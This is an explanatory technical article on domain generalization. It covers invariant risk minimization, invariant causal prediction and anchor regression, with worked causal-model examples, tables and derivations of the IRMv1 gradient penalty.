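# Invariant risk minimization and invariant causal mechanisms for domain generalization

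## Predicting in an environment never seen in training

Domain generalization is the problem of learning, from several sources of data, a predictor that works on a source not seen in training. A source, which might be a hospital, country, camera or year, is usually called an "environment" or "domain". Ordinary machine learning assumes that training and test examples come from the same probability distribution. Domain generalization drops this assumption, so its methods need another one. One large family of methods looks for features of the input that behave the same way in every training environment, on the assumption that they will also do so in a new one.

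*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example, a set of labelled photographs in which most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. A neural network can reach a low training error on these photographs by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, but it then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach. The landscape is a spurious feature, meaning one whose relation to the label differs between environments. The prediction should rest on the animal's shape instead.

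In a real version of the thought experiment, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave a commercial image tagger photographs of cows. For a cow in a pasture, the top label was "cow", with confidence 0.99. For one photograph of cows by the sea, the top five labels included water and beach but no animal, and for another the most specific animal label was "mammal". A few photographs are weak evidence, but the main experiment was better controlled. It used pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes, so each camera's background is nearly constant. They trained a classifier on pictures from ten camera traps in the American Southwest, then tested it on new pictures from the same ten places and on pictures from nine others. The error was 19.06% at the familiar places and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each picture to the animal,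 which removes most of the background, reduced the errors to 8.14% and 19.56%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the error at new places was still more than double the error at familiar ones. The overall mix of species was similar in both groups, so it probably does not explain the higher error at new places.

Those models date from 2018, but the problem is still open. *WildIng* (2026), a study of animal recognition across regions, uses the same collection as one of its two test sets.

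### Pooled training and worst-case risk

Write X for the input, Y for the label and e for an environment. Each environment has its own joint distribution P(X^e, Y^e). The risk of a predictor f in that environment is its expected loss there:

R^e(f) = E[ℓ(f(X^e), Y^e)],

where ℓ measures how bad a single prediction is. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), merges the data from all training environments and picks the predictor with the lowest average loss.

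In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand in pastures, and 90% in another's. If both countries contribute equally to a pooled dataset, 85% of its cows have a green background, and a rule based on green does well on that data. Pooling removes the difference between the countries, which is the only sign in the data that the association is unstable. Routine shuffling also removes such differences. The original NIST handwritten digits came from different writers under different conditions, while the popular MNIST version mixes the writers so that training and test sets look alike.

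The usual goal in this literature is stricter than a low average. It is a low worst-case risk,

R(f) = max R^e(f) over all environments e that may occur,

including those that nobody has observed. Taking the maximum over the training environments alone does not achieve this. Arjovsky and colleagues prove, under regularity conditions, that the solution to that problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks. Reweighting the two countries leaves green a useful clue in both.

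Domain adaptation is easier because unlabelled data from the test environment, such as the beach photographs without their labels, are available during training. A method can measure how the new inputs differ from the old ones and adjust to them. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf (2013), in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation*, point out that if each patient is an environment, the adaptation has to be repeated for every new patient, and that this time matters in medical diagnosis. The theoretical guarantees for adaptation also don't carry over to unseen environments, because they assume that the test inputs are available. Chevalley, Bunne and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Causal Mechanisms through Distribution Matching*, note that without further assumptions, nothing implies that features distributed alike across the training environments will help in an unseen one.

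### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Chevalley and colleagues see "little hope" of generalizing without assumptions, because the test environment could shift arbitrarily. In a two-class problem, for any fixed classifier, there could be an environment where the correct label is always the opposite of the classifier's output. Every fixed classifier therefore has a worst-case error of 100%, however well it did in training, while a coin toss has a worst-case error of 50%. More training data cannot help, because it places no limit on the test environment. So a useful theory needs an assumption about what the unseen environment shares with the training environments.

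The earliest work did this statistically. In 2011 Blanchard, Lee and Scott, in *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample*, posed the problem for flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that measures physical and chemical properties of single cells in a blood sample. Before a diagnosis, an expert must pick out the cells of the relevant type for each patient. The paper treats each patient as an environment and lets both P(X) and P(Y|X) differ between patients, but it assumes that the patients' distributions are independent draws from one distribution over distributions. A new patient then relates to earlier patients much as a new example relates to training examples in ordinary learning. Under technical conditions, the error averaged over patients approaches the best possible as the numbers of patients and cells grow, but this result doesn't bound the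 error for the worst patient.

The predictor in that paper takes two inputs, the cell to classify and the whole unlabelled sample from the new patient, so it adjusts without retraining. After training on 10 patients, it misclassified 2.29% of cells in 25 others, while pooled training misclassified 2.32%, a difference too small to count as a practical gain. Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021) later defined domain generalization as learning from several labelled data sets for a future task with no labelled data. This definition still allows an unlabelled test sample, whereas most work on invariance assumes no test data at all.

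Muandet and colleagues introduced the search for invariant features. Their algorithm, Domain-Invariant Component Analysis, transforms the inputs to make the training environments as similar as possible while preserving what the inputs reveal about the label. On blood samples from 20 new patients, it reached 94.16% accuracy, against 93.57% for the same classifier on the raw measurements, with standard deviations above 0.7 for both. The method requires the relation between input and label to be stable or to vary smoothly with the distribution of inputs, and this condition had more influence than the result. Muandet and colleagues concede that many applications violate it and that how to generalize in those cases was unclear. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) sorts a decade of methods into four strategies: learning invariant features, parameter sharing, meta-learning and data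 augmentation.

### What can change between environments

A joint distribution factorizes in two ways, as P(X)P(Y|X) and as P(Y)P(X|Y). The common kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. For example, two patients may have very different mixtures of cells, but a cell with a given chemistry is the same type in both. This is the milder case, but it can still cause errors, because a model fitted to finite data may be accurate only where the training inputs were dense, and the new inputs may lie elsewhere.

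Under label shift, P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. *Doubly Flexible Estimation under Label Shift* (2023) gives the example of pneumonia, which becomes more common when the flu season starts, while the way it produces symptoms stays much the same. Suppose a symptom appears in 90% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it. If 1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the symptom has about an 8% chance of having the disease. If 10% of patients have pneumonia, the chance is 50%. So P(Y|X) also changes, but anyone who knows the new frequency of the disease can correct for this with Bayes' rule.

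In general, P(Y|X) changes and no such correction is available. In the cow example, the share of cows on grass differs between countries, so a green background is stronger evidence of a cow in one country than in another, even if cows are equally common in both.

*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) connects these shifts to the direction of cause and effect. Covariate shift is the natural expectation in causal prediction, which infers an effect from its causes, and label shift is the natural expectation in anticausal prediction, which infers a cause from its effects, as a doctor does with symptoms. Reading handwritten digits is anticausal on this account, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that both assumptions can hold when the input fully determines the label, since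 P(Y|X) then stays fixed even if the label causes the input.

### Structural causal models and interventions

A structural causal model makes these ideas exact. It is a set of equations, one per variable, each giving the variable as a function of its direct causes and an independent noise term. Arjovsky and colleagues use a model with a cause X₁, a label Y and an effect X₂:

- X₁ ← Gaussian noise with variance σ²
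- Y ← X₁ + Gaussian noise with variance σ²
- X₂ ← Y + Gaussian noise with variance 1

Each arrow means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side. An intervention replaces one or more of the equations and leaves the others unchanged, which creates a new environment. For instance, replacing the third equation with X₂ ← 0 describes an environment in which the effect, X₂, no longer carries any information about the label, as when an instrument breaks.

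Suppose two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. A least-squares regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both. A regression on both variables gives X₁ the weight 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ the weight σ²/(σ² + 1), so the weight on X₂ is 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. Pooling equal amounts of data from the two environments gives weights of 1/16 on X₁ and 15/16 on X₂. The pooled rule has a mean squared error of about 0.94 on the training data, while the rule that uses only the cause, X₁, has an error of 15. ERM therefore selects the pooled rule, which relies mostly on the effect, X₂.

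If an intervention fixes X₂ at one million, the error of the cause-only rule does not change, but the pooled rule predicts values above 900,000 for a label that is still near zero. Since X₂ can take any value, the pooled rule's worst-case risk is infinite. The cause-only rule, Ŷ = X₁, is the only one of these linear rules whose worst-case risk is finite. In environments like the training ones, however, its squared error is sixteen times as large as the pooled rule's.

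All this depends on the equation for Y staying the same while the others change. The reason to expect this is what Schölkopf and colleagues call the independence of mechanism and input. The process that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often each value of the cause occurs, so a change in one gives no reason to expect a change in the other. Their example is gene splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic transcripts. The mechanism may well be stable across species even though their genomes differ, so a model that has captured it might still predict well in a new species.

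Whether the equation for Y stays the same in a new environment depends on which interventions occur, and algebra cannot guarantee it. A hospital can change its criteria for a diagnosis, for example, which changes the equation for Y, and predictions based on past data may then be wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore consider only environments produced by valid interventions. An intervention is valid if the causal graph still has no cycles, the mean of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and the variance of Y given those causes, which may change, stays within a finite range.

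### What a method can hold constant

With inputs such as images, the variables of interest are not measured directly, and individual pixels have little causal effect. A method therefore learns a representation Φ, which maps the input to features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) sorts these methods by what they require to be the same in every environment.

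Distribution matching, used by Muandet and colleagues and later by Chevalley and colleagues, holds P(Φ) constant, so the features have the same distribution everywhere, regardless of the labels. Conditional matching holds P(Φ|Y) constant, so the features of cows have the same distribution in every country, and so do the features of camels. Invariant causal prediction and several successors of invariant risk minimization hold P(Y|Φ) constant, so the same features imply the same distribution of labels everywhere. Invariant risk minimization requires only that the mean E[Y|Φ] be constant, which is a weaker condition.

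These conditions can conflict. Suppose Φ in the three-variable model is the cause X₁, the feature that protects against interventions on X₂. Its variance σ² differs between environments, so P(Φ) changes. P(Φ|Y) also changes, because the variance of X₁ given Y is σ²/2, and P(Y|Φ) changes because the noise in Y depends on σ². Only E[Y|Φ] = X₁ stays the same. In the pneumonia example, with the symptom as the feature, P(Φ|Y) is constant, while P(Φ), P(Y|Φ) and E[Y|Φ] all change with the season. The conflict disappears when P(Y) and P(Φ|Y) are both fixed, since together they determine the other quantities. Which condition suits a problem depends on how the label arises and whether its frequency changes.

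Invariance alone is also too easy to satisfy. A representation that maps every input to the same number has the same distribution in all environments, and it meets the other conditions too if the label frequencies are equal across environments. But it allows no better prediction than the average label. Every method therefore has to require accuracy on the training data as well as invariance. When the causes of Y are among the measured variables, a method can do this simply by searching through subsets of those variables.

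## Invariant causal prediction among measured variables

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this search into a statistical procedure, invariant causal prediction (ICP). Their aim was to discover the direct causes of Y, but the assumption behind the procedure also matters for prediction. It requires some set S* of the measured variables for which

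Y^e = μ + γ*·X^e_{S*} + ε^e

in every environment e. The intercept μ and the coefficients γ* are the same everywhere, and the noise ε^e is independent of the variables in S* and has the same distribution everywhere. The inputs themselves may have any distribution. In a linear structural causal model with no unmeasured variables, the direct causes of Y form such a set, provided that no intervention acts on Y.

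The condition applies to the whole set of variables, and *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) explains why they cannot be tested one by one instead. Suppose Y is the sum of two independent causes and some noise, and the mean of the second cause rises by 5 in a new environment. The regression on both causes stays the same, but the intercept of the regression on the first cause alone rises by 5, so a test of that cause by itself would reject it.

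### Testing every subset

ICP has three steps:

1. For each subset S of the measured variables, including the empty set, fit a linear regression of Y on S.
2. Test whether the same coefficients and the same residual distribution fit all environments. Discard S if the test rejects this at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Output the variables that belong to every remaining subset.

Peters and colleagues propose two versions of the test. The first leaves out each environment in turn, fits the regression on the others, and checks whether the prediction errors in the left-out environment are larger than chance would explain. The second, which is faster, fits a single regression to the pooled data and compares the mean and variance of the residuals in each environment with those in the other environments. It ignores the sampling error in the coefficients but extends easily to logistic and nonlinear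 regression.

If the assumption holds, the output Ŝ satisfies

P(Ŝ ⊆ S*) ≥ 1 − α,

so at α = 5% there is at least a 95% chance that every variable in the output is a direct cause of Y. The proof takes two lines. The set S* passes a valid test with probability at least 1 − α. When it passes, the intersection cannot contain anything outside S*, however many mistakes the test makes about other subsets. This is why ICP needs no correction for the number of subsets it tests.

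In simulations with 100 randomly chosen linear models, ICP kept the rate of false causes at or below its 5% target. Every competing method had an error rate of 40% or more in some of the models. But ICP was the best method for recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 models, while LiNGAM, which exploits non-Gaussian noise, was the best in 54.

The main test on real data used the activity of 6,170 yeast genes, measured in 160 ordinary samples and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the deletion strains the other. Peters and colleagues checked each predicted cause using a deletion strain left out of the training data. ICP produced eight cause-effect pairs that they could check, and six were correct, whereas random guessing would be right 9.2% of the time. Two other causal discovery methods each had two correct pairs among their top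 eight. Eight is a very small yield from about nine million possible pairs, even allowing for the strict significance threshold and a rule that kept only results with a single cause.

### Why the output is often empty

An empty output satisfies the guarantee because it contains no false causes. Step 3 also makes an empty output likely, since the intersection is empty if any two of the remaining subsets have no variable in common. The output is also empty whenever the test keeps the empty set, which happens if Y has the same distribution in every environment, as it always does when there is only one.

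ICP may fail to identify the causes of Y even when the environments include interventions on every cause. Peters and colleagues construct an example with two causes, A and B, where Y = A + B + noise and B = −A + noise. One environment has no intervention, another fixes A at zero, and a third fixes B at zero. If the noise terms of A and B have the same distribution, Y has the same distribution in all three environments and ICP returns nothing. The example relies on an unusual exact cancellation. For linear models with Gaussian noise, they prove that ICP finds all the direct causes, given unlimited data, if for each variable other than Y some environment intervenes on that variable alone and fixes it at a value other than its usual mean.

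Data collected in different hospitals or countries offer no such assurance. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) observe that ICP's output easily collapses to the empty set when there are too few interventions. A milder form of the problem appeared when Peters and colleagues used 13 attributes of 4,739 American school pupils to explain who earned a bachelor's degree. Their two environments were pupils living near a four-year college and pupils living further away. ICP kept 1,565 of the 8,192 possible subsets of attributes. Only the pupil's test score and having a father without a college degree had a clear effect across all the subsets it kept.

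*Invariant Ancestry Search* (2022) obtains a larger output than ICP by taking the union of all minimal invariant sets, which are invariant sets with no invariant proper subset. This union contains every variable ICP would find and consists only of direct or indirect causes of Y. It is still empty when Y has the same distribution in every environment, because the empty set is then the only minimal invariant set.

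### The three-variable example

ICP fails differently on the earlier example from Arjovsky and colleagues. In that example, X₁ causes Y, Y causes X₂, and the variance σ² of both X₁ and the noise in Y is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. The table gives the regression for each subset. Its last column gives the prediction when an intervention sets X₂ to one million while Y remains near zero.

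| Variables used | Weights at σ² = 10 | Weights at σ² = 20 | Residual variance at σ² = 10 and 20 | Prediction when X₂ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 20 and 40 | 0 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 10 and 20 | X₁ |
| X₂ | 0.952 | 0.976 | 0.952 and 0.976 | about 952,000 or 976,000 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.091 and 0.909 | 0.048 and 0.952 | 0.909 and 0.952 | about 909,000 or 952,000 |

ERM keeps X₂ because rules that use it are far more accurate on the training data. Minimizing the worst error across the training environments also keeps it. Every linear rule in this model has at least as large an error at σ² = 20 as at σ² = 10, so the solution is the regression fitted to the noisier environment. That regression gives X₂ a weight of 0.952, slightly more than the 0.938 from pooling the environments. A common correction subtracts the variance of Y from each environment's error so that noisy environments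 don't dominate. With this correction, the solution is the regression for σ² = 10, which still gives X₂ a weight of 0.909.

ICP rejects the correct set because the residual variance doubles, even though the coefficient of X₁ is stable. This violates the assumption that ε^e has the same distribution in every environment. The other three subsets also fail, so with unlimited data ICP rejects all four and identifies no cause.

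With less data, the result can be worse. Given 1,000 observations per environment, the faster test would almost always reject X₁. It would usually keep both X₂ alone and the pair, because the residual variance of the regression on X₂ differs by only about 2% between the environments, too little to detect. ICP would then output X₂, the effect. This does not contradict the guarantee, which applies only if some set satisfies the assumption. In larger simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, with three environments and ten-dimensional versions of X₁ and X₂, ICP was conservative and rejected most variables as causes.

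Peters and colleagues describe an extension for interventions on Y, which accepts a subset if it is invariant across all but a few environments. The extension cannot help here because removing one of the two environments leaves nothing to compare.

### When using only the causes is optimal

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, prove that regressing Y on the invariant set S* alone gives the lowest worst-case squared error of any linear rule. The worst case covers every test environment that preserves the relation between Y and the variables in S*, whatever happens to the other variables. They assume that this relation is linear and the same in all training environments.

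The noise has the same variance in every permitted environment, so the regression on S* has the same error in all of them. In one permitted environment, the other variables are noise unrelated to Y or S*. No rule can have a lower error than the regression on S* there, so no rule can have a lower worst-case error. Arjovsky and colleagues state a similar result for direct causes, in which the variance of the noise in Y can change within a finite range, as it does in the three-variable example.

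The theorem assumes that the relation also holds in the test environment, which Rojas-Carulla and colleagues stress nobody can test on training data. The theorem also takes the invariant set as given. When there are several candidate sets, the largest is not always the best. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a condition on the causal graph under which using all the stable variables is optimal, and a counterexample where the condition fails.

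A rule that is optimal in the worst case can lose a lot of accuracy when the changes are small. Suppose that, in an environment with σ² = 15 in the three-variable example, a faulty instrument adds a constant t to every reading of X₂. The pooled rule has a squared error of about 0.94 + 0.88t², while the rule based on X₁ has an error of 15, so the pooled rule is more accurate for any t between about −4 and 4. Gu and colleagues make the same point with pictures of cows and camels. Suppose that the background matches the animal in 95% of one environment's pictures and 70% of another's. An invariant rule ignores the background, which is right if the association might reverse completely, but the background remains a useful clue wherever it matches in more than half of the pictures.

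Rojas-Carulla and colleagues study a model in which Y affects another variable with a strength that varies randomly between environments. If the strengths average zero, the invariant rule has a lower expected error in new environments than a rule fitted to the pooled data. If their average is not zero, the invariant rule does better only when the strengths vary enough.

### Anchor regression as a compromise

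Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, protect against changes up to a chosen size instead of changes of any size. Their method uses an "anchor" A, a variable that may influence the others but that none of them influences, such as the environment label. For a number γ ≥ 0, it chooses the coefficients b that minimize

E[((Id − P_A)(Y − Xᵀb))²] + γ E[(P_A(Y − Xᵀb))²].

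Id leaves the residual Y − Xᵀb unchanged, and P_A projects it onto A. If A is the environment label, P_A replaces each residual with the average residual in its environment. The first term then measures how much residuals vary within environments, and the second measures how much their averages differ between environments. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary least squares, and a larger γ puts more weight on making the average residuals equal. As γ goes to infinity, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, which economists use to estimate causal effects when an outside factor shifts the cause.

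Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, this objective equals the largest expected squared error over a set of shifts. The shifts go in the directions in which A moved the variables during training, and γ sets their maximum size. In their worked example, a hidden variable H affects both X and Y:

- H ← noise
- X ← A + H + noise
- Y ← X + 2H + noise

The anchor A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each noise term has variance 1. The true effect of X on Y is 1, but least squares estimates it as 1.67 because X is correlated with H. In the test environment, a constant t replaces A. The table gives the expected squared error for several values of t.

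| γ | Weight on X | Error at t = 0 | Error at t = 1.8 | Error at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.00 | 6.24 | 28.00 |
| 1 (least squares) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 4.66 | 14.33 |
| 5 | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.28 | 6.06 |
| Infinite (causal effect) | 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error whatever the shift, but it is the least accurate of the four when there is no shift. The coefficient for γ = 5 has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √5 (about 2.24), and it remains more accurate than the causal coefficient for shifts up to about 3.46. Choosing γ well therefore requires judging how large future shifts will be.

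The causal coefficient no longer protects against shifts if the intervention acts on H instead of X. In a second example of this kind, Rothenhäusler and colleagues found that it had a larger error than both least squares and anchor regression with γ = 5 at every size of shift. The worst-case argument for using causes covers interventions on the inputs, but not on hidden variables that also affect Y. According to *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023), hidden common causes also break the invariance that ICP tests, even for the true causal coefficients. That paper's method, DRIG, extends the compromise to more general interventions on the noise.

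With the environment label as the anchor, anchor regression responds only to differences in means between environments. The environments in the three-variable example differ in their variances, but every variable has mean zero in both, so the average residuals are always equal and the second term vanishes. Every positive γ therefore gives the pooled rule, with its weight of 0.938 on X₂.

### From subsets of variables to learned features

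Testing every subset becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The 13 attributes in the school data give 8,192 subsets, and 30 attributes would give more than a billion. ICP can stop early if it accepts the empty set, but a non-empty answer generally requires the full search. Peters and colleagues suggest limiting the size of the subsets or selecting promising variables beforehand. They did both for the yeast data, with ten candidate causes per gene and at most three variables per subset. But the guarantee no longer holds if the preselection drops a true cause.

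A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the difficulty in general. Gu and colleagues prove that, for a linear model and two environments, it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments, even when all the covariances are known exactly. No known algorithm solves every NP-hard problem of this kind in polynomial time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The problem remains hard even if approximately correct predictions are enough. Their alternative adds a penalty to pooled least squares that is larger for variables whose inclusion makes predictions differ more between environments. A stronger penalty moves the solution from the pooled one towards the causal one, but reaching the causal solution with a reasonable amount of computation requires extra conditions on how the variables are related.

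Searching every subset of variables is infeasible for images, since a handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels and therefore about 10^236 subsets. Even unlimited computing power would not help much, because ICP assumes that the causes of Y are among the measured variables, and pixels are not causes in this sense. The same pixel may show a cow's head in one picture and grass in the next, so no fixed subset of pixels corresponds to the animal's shape. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that the formal guarantees for finding invariant features come from settings where at least some of the relevant variables are observed. Causal discovery is much harder when the data are a complicated function of hidden factors, as images are.

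Invariant risk minimization therefore learns the features instead of choosing them from a list. It requires only a stable mean, which is a weaker condition than ICP's, so in the three-variable example it also accepts X₁, which ICP rejects.

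## Invariant risk minimization and its gradient penalty

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for a representation Φ for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. In the cow example, the landscape does not meet this condition, but the animal's shape does, as long as it predicts the label in the same way everywhere. Arjovsky and colleagues compare this to physics, where equations that describe both a falling apple and the motion of the planets seem likely to hold much more widely.

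As an optimization problem, IRM is

minimize Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to w ∈ arg min_w̄ R^e(w̄∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The sum is the ordinary training risk, with each environment counted equally, and the constraint adds the invariance. Suppose the environments are hospitals, and one hospital could reduce its error by refitting the classifier w to its own patients while keeping Φ fixed. Then w is not optimal for that hospital, and the pair (Φ, w) violates the constraint. ERM has no such requirement, so it can produce a classifier that is overconfident in one hospital and underconfident in another.

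### What the constraint requires of the features

For common loss functions, the constraint holds exactly when E[Y|Φ] is the same in every environment. For the examples in environment e whose features equal h, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their mean label, E[Y^e|Φ(X^e) = h]. One classifier can therefore be optimal in two environments only if the two means agree at every h that occurs in both. If they do, the classifier that outputs these means is optimal in both.

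The same holds for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The average loss at h is lowest when the model gives each label its true frequency there, and for a label coded as 0 or 1, the frequency of 1 is the mean. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), adds that in classification the condition fixes the whole distribution P(Y|Φ), not only the mean.

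The constraint applies only where the features from different countries overlap. Suppose all the photographs from one country carry a watermark and none from the other do, and Φ records both the watermark and the background. No feature value then occurs in both countries, so a single classifier can apply one country's rule to the watermarked pictures and the other country's rule to the rest. The constraint holds even though the prediction still depends on the background. Arjovsky and colleagues restrict w to linear functions, partly in the hope that a simple rule that fits several separate regions of the feature space also holds in unobserved regions. This restriction does not exclude the watermark rule if Φ is flexible, because Φ itself can apply a different rule to each country.

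If the invariance does extend to new environments, it limits the error there. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* proves this under three assumptions:

- The loss never exceeds some number C.
- At every feature value, the expected loss in one training environment is at most ε.
- At every feature value, the label distributions of any two environments differ by at most δ, where δ is the largest difference in the probability of any event.

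The expected loss in any environment is then at most ε + Cδ. This bound holds even if a new environment contains the feature values in different proportions, because the loss is low at each value. For an error rate, C is 1, so ε = 5% and δ = 2% give an error of at most 7%. However, δ has to cover unseen environments as well, and IRM enforces invariance only in the training environments. Whether that invariance extends to unseen environments depends on how many training environments there are and how much they differ.

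### From a constraint to a penalty

The constraint is hard to enforce directly, because checking a single candidate Φ means solving a separate training problem in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore replace it with a penalty:

minimize Σ_e [R^e(w∘Φ) + λ D(w, Φ, e)].

D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e, and λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. Gradient descent needs a D that changes smoothly with Φ and w.

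If w is a linear regression on the features, its optimal value in environment e has a formula:

w^e = E[ΦΦᵀ]⁻¹ E[ΦY].

The squared distance between w and w^e, an obvious choice for D, works badly even in the three-variable example, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Let Φ = (X₁, cX₂), where c sets how strongly the representation depends on the effect, and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is always X₁. The aim is to reach c = 0. In the environment with σ² = 10, the optimal classifier for any nonzero c is (1/11, 10/(11c)), because a smaller feature needs a larger weight to have the same influence. The squared distance from w is then about 0.83 + 0.83/c². It rises from 1.7 at c = 1 to 83 at c = 0.1 and about 8,300 at c = 0.01, then drops to zero at exactly c = 0, where the second feature disappears and w becomes optimal. Gradient descent would therefore move c away from zero. Arjovsky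 and colleagues found that even heavy regularization of the regression did not fix the problem.

The matrix inverse causes the trouble, and multiplying both sides by the matrix removes it. The optimal w satisfies the normal equations, E[ΦΦᵀ]w = E[ΦY], which state that the derivative of the squared error is zero. The new measure is the extent to which w violates them:

D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[ΦΦᵀ]w − E[ΦY]‖².

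This penalty is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example, it equals 100c² in the environment with σ² = 10 and 400c² in the one with σ² = 20. Both curves are smooth with a minimum at c = 0, so gradient descent now moves towards the invariant representation.

### Why the classifier can be the number 1

This penalty can still be brought arbitrarily close to zero without making the predictor any more invariant. Halving Φ and doubling w leaves every prediction unchanged, but it halves the violation of the normal equations, so the squared violation falls to a quarter. Repeating this rescaling shrinks the penalty further each time.

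Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w in advance and optimizing only Φ. Because Φ can absorb any invertible change to the features, every invariant predictor with a non-zero w has an equivalent version with the chosen w. With w = (1, 0, …, 0), for example, only the first feature affects the prediction, which seems to defeat the purpose of learning a representation.

Their Theorem 4 explains why this is acceptable when both Φ and w are linear. The product of the two is then a single vector of coefficients, v = Φᵀw. For convex, differentiable risks, some Φ and w make v an invariant predictor if and only if

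v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 for every environment e.

If w is optimal on Φ in every environment, the derivative of the risk with respect to w, Φ∇R^e(v), is zero. Multiplying it by wᵀ gives v · ∇R^e(v) = 0. Conversely, if v satisfies this condition, we can choose a representation whose only feature is the prediction vᵀX. The classifier is then a single number w, and the derivative of R^e(wv) at w = 1 is v · ∇R^e(v), which is zero. Because the risk is convex, w = 1 is optimal in every environment.

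So a representation with one output and a classifier equal to 1 can express every linear invariant predictor. The condition also has a simple meaning: in no environment would multiplying all the predictions by a constant reduce the error. This leads to the practical version of IRM, called IRMv1:

minimize Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} R^e(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ.

Here Φ is the whole predictor, for example an entire neural network. The number w is included only so that we can differentiate with respect to it. For squared error, the penalty is 4 times D_lin, and λ absorbs the factor of 4. The same expression works for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. If Φ has several outputs, as in multiclass classification, w multiplies all of them.

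In the three-variable example, the condition can be solved by hand. For the rule Ŷ = aX₁ + bX₂, the derivative with respect to w is

2[b² − σ²((a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b))].

It can be zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1.

| Rule | Derivative at σ² = 10 | Derivative at σ² = 20 | Sum of the two risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ŷ = 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Ŷ = X₁ | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Pooled least squares | 0.59 | −0.59 | 1.9 |

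The pooled rule's predictions are slightly too large for one environment and slightly too small for the other, so its penalty is positive. Two rules have zero penalty, and of these, the one based on X₁ has the lower risk.

This solution is exact only as λ goes to infinity. At Ŷ = X₁ the penalty and its gradient are both zero, but moving some weight to X₂ still lowers the risk, so the minimum has some weight on X₂ at every finite λ. Numerically, that weight is about 0.12 at λ = 10,000 and about 0.03 at λ = 1,000,000. If an intervention sets X₂ to one million, a weight of 0.03 adds about 30,000 to the prediction. A large λ therefore protects well against moderate interventions but does not keep the worst-case risk finite, as the causal rule does.

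A smooth penalty also has an advantage over a statistical test, which either accepts or rejects. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that if a relation is only approximately the same in all environments, IRM should return an approximately invariant predictor. ICP may reject every set of variables in that case.

### A penalty with more than one minimum

A model that always predicts zero (Ŷ = 0, the first row of the table) has zero penalty, because rescaling its predictions does not change them. For squared loss, the solutions of v · ∇R^e(v) = 0 in one environment form an ellipsoid that passes through v = 0. Arjovsky and colleagues show that the ellipsoids of several environments can intersect in separate pieces, one of which contains v = 0. The objective is therefore non-convex even for a linear model, and the result can depend on where training starts.

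*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026) shows that if a model has one coefficient β and its risk in environment e is a constant minus c_eβ plus q_eβ²/2, the penalty is the average over environments of (q_eβ² − c_eβ)². If every c_e and q_e equals 1, the risk has a single minimum at β = 1, but the penalty is zero at both β = 0 and β = 1 and peaks between them at β = 0.5. Gradient descent on the penalty alone therefore ends at the useful solution, β = 1, if it starts at 0.6, and at the useless one, β = 0, if it starts at 0.4. The risk term pulls towards β = 1 but has little influence when λ is large.

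Restricting w to linear functions also means that the penalty can miss a non-invariant predictor. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of a representation that maps every input to zero. Every linear classifier then outputs zero, so they are all equally good and the penalty vanishes. The predictor is still not invariant if the mean label differs from zero, because a classifier that could output a constant would do better. The risk term rules out this representation, but Arjovsky and colleagues leave open whether other non-invariant predictors can satisfy both terms.

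A second example concerns models that are too simple. If Y = X², where X is Gaussian with mean zero and a variance that differs between environments, the only invariant linear rule in X predicts zero everywhere, even though X is the sole cause of Y and determines it completely. For such models, they advise lowering λ by cross-validation and falling back on ERM.

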